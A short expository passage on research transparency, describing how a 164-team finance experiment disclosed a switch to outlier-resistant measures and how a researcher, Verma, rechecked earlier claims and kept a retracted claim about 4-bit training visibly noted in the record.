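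Plans can also change. The finance experiment with 164 teams had a filed plan, but then one team reported that market efficiency was changing by 74,491% a year, which would have made an ordinary average useless. The organisers switched to measures that a single extreme value can't distort, disclosed the switch, and explained how the new results differed from the planned ones. Readers could then judge the change for themselves, which is all a plan needs to make possible.

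The same openness helps when standards improve after publication. Verma rechecked earlier claims using a stricter test of how much results vary between seeds. One claim held up, and another turned out to be stronger than Verma had first stated. The retracted claim about 4-bit training stayed in the record with a visible note, so that anyone who had relied on it could see what had changed.
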